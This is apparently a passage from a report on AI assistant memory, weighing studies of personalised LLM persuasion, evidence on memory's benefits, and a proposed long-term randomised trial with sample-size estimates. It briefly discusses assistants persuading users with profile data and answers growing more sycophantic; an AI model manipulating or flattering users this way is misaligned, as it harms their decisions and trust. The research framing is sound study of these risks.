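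### Why studies of personalised persuasion disagree

A company or campaign could also use a profile to change someone's mind. Salvi and colleagues tested this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) by having 900 people debate a topic online with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When human and GPT-4 opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without them, it had no clear advantage.

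Hackenburg and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), based on experiments with nearly 77,000 people. They used instructions and extra training to make models tailor arguments to people's demographic details or existing attitudes. According to Akbulut and colleagues, this had a small effect on persuasion compared with the model's size, its general training and the rhetorical strategy it used.

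The studies partly disagree because they made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' best-known figure compares a personalised model with a human opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI persuasion with and without personalisation, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. Tailoring arguments to someone's age may also add little when a model is already very persuasive, because a good argument for a tax policy works on people of most ages.

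Results also depend on the subject and how researchers measure success. In a 2024 study, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT tailor messages about consumer products, health and politics to people's personalities or political ideology. People rated the tailored messages as more persuasive, and the messages also affected behavioural measures such as willingness to pay or donate. People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds, so the effect on willingness to pay is stronger evidence. Personality may also affect which holiday appeals to someone more than it affects their view of immigration.

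None of these experiments used a profile built from months of private conversation. A note that Nora "tends to worry too much about symptoms" explains why she might buy a €90 food intolerance test much better than demographic facts do, and a long chat history might reveal when she is most worried. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that simple political targeting adds little, but weak evidence about an assistant that knows someone well. Researchers could test such an assistant fairly easily by giving two versions the same product to recommend, letting only one see the user's profile, and counting purchases. They would have to use a harmless product and refund the buyers.

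### Measured benefits of continuity

Memory's benefits have been nearly as hard to demonstrate as its harms. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants did not find the assistant more helpful when it had memory, and in the five-day trial, memory did not make the chatbot significantly more useful. These results do not support companies' claims that memory is a major improvement. But participants in both trials discussed set topics for a few minutes at a time and had little they needed the assistant to remember. Neither trial included tasks that depend more on memory, such as finding a restaurant that suits a user's allergy.

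Emotional support over several weeks should be a better test, since having to explain a problem again can be tiring. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 60 adults who discussed a recent source of stress with a chatbot every two days for four weeks. Both groups' chatbots remembered earlier conversations. One group also wore a smart ring, and their chatbot remembered the ring's data on their sleep, heart rate and activity. In the ring group, 44.4% of people praised the personalisation, compared with 14.3% in the other group. Stress scores fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

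The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned people to groups partly by which of two flyers they had answered, not at random. One flyer advertised the ring, and people who volunteer to wear a ring may be more interested in their health. Both groups had a chatbot with some memory, so the study can't show what memory of conversations contributes. It does suggest that richer memory can make support feel more personal, but this involves recording a large amount of health data.

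A meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials, cited by Quan and colleagues, found that AI support reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term but not significantly in the long term. Trials with more personalisation tended to show larger effects, though they may have differed in other ways too. Quan and colleagues also mention CareCall, a public health service that checks in on people by phone. Its long-term memory made the system more familiar and led people to disclose more about their health. More disclosure is useful to a health service, but it would be a reason for concern if the company running the system sold advertising.

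The most credible benefit of memory is not having to repeat the same details, which disabled users described to Taheri and colleagues. Neither of the trials that randomised memory measured this. A fair test would measure how often people have to explain something again, how long a task takes and how many answers are unusable because the assistant didn't know something important. Memory could greatly improve all three for a blind user like Sam without changing scores on a wellbeing questionnaire.

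### A trial that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would use a real assistant and last long enough for it to build a detailed profile, probably a year. Researchers could recruit new users and randomly assign them to one of three versions: no memory, the company's normal memory, or a more cautious memory that records both sides of an argument and has no general instruction to tailor answers. Comparing the two kinds of memory would show whether any harm comes from remembering people or from the way the company does it. Recruiting new users would avoid taking memory away from people who already rely on it.

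Participants should use the assistant as much or as little as they like, because memory might change how much they use it. They should also be free to change their settings. Some people in the group without memory will turn it on, and some in the group with memory will turn it off, perhaps after a bad experience. The researchers should still count everyone in the group they started in. Otherwise the results for memory would leave out the people it served worst, and memory would look better than it is.

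Once a month, the researchers could also copy the accounts of participants who had agreed to this and compare answers with and without the profile. This would show how much memory was changing the answers those participants received while the trial was following their lives. If answers became more sycophantic but people's relationships and decisions stayed the same, the case for regulating memory's behavioural effects would be much weaker than it appears from the experiments on models.

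The researchers should publish a short list of main outcomes before they start, because measuring many outcomes and choosing which to report afterwards can support almost any conclusion. The list might include satisfaction with friends and family, signs of dependence, money spent on the assistant's recommendations, and time saved on everyday tasks. Some outcomes should come from records rather than questionnaires, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial could easily tell whether their assistant remembered them, and knowing this might affect their answers. Independent researchers should control the analysis and be free to publish it whatever the results.

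The trial would have to be large. For a simple comparison of two groups, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is

*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional level of significance. The effect of sycophancy on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial was 0.2, which requires about 390 people per group. If memory had a third of that effect, about 0.07, each group would need some 3,200, and more to allow for people who drop out over a year. This is far beyond most university budgets but small for a company that already tests new features on its users.

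Even a trial of that size would be too small to detect effects on the rarest and worst outcomes. If one user in 10,000 had a severe crisis in a given year and memory doubled the risk, detecting the difference would take more than 200,000 people in each group, and no ethical trial could wait for the crises to happen without intervening. Evidence about cases like Adam Raine's will have to come mainly from investigating individual incidents and from companies' records of what their assistants remembered and said.
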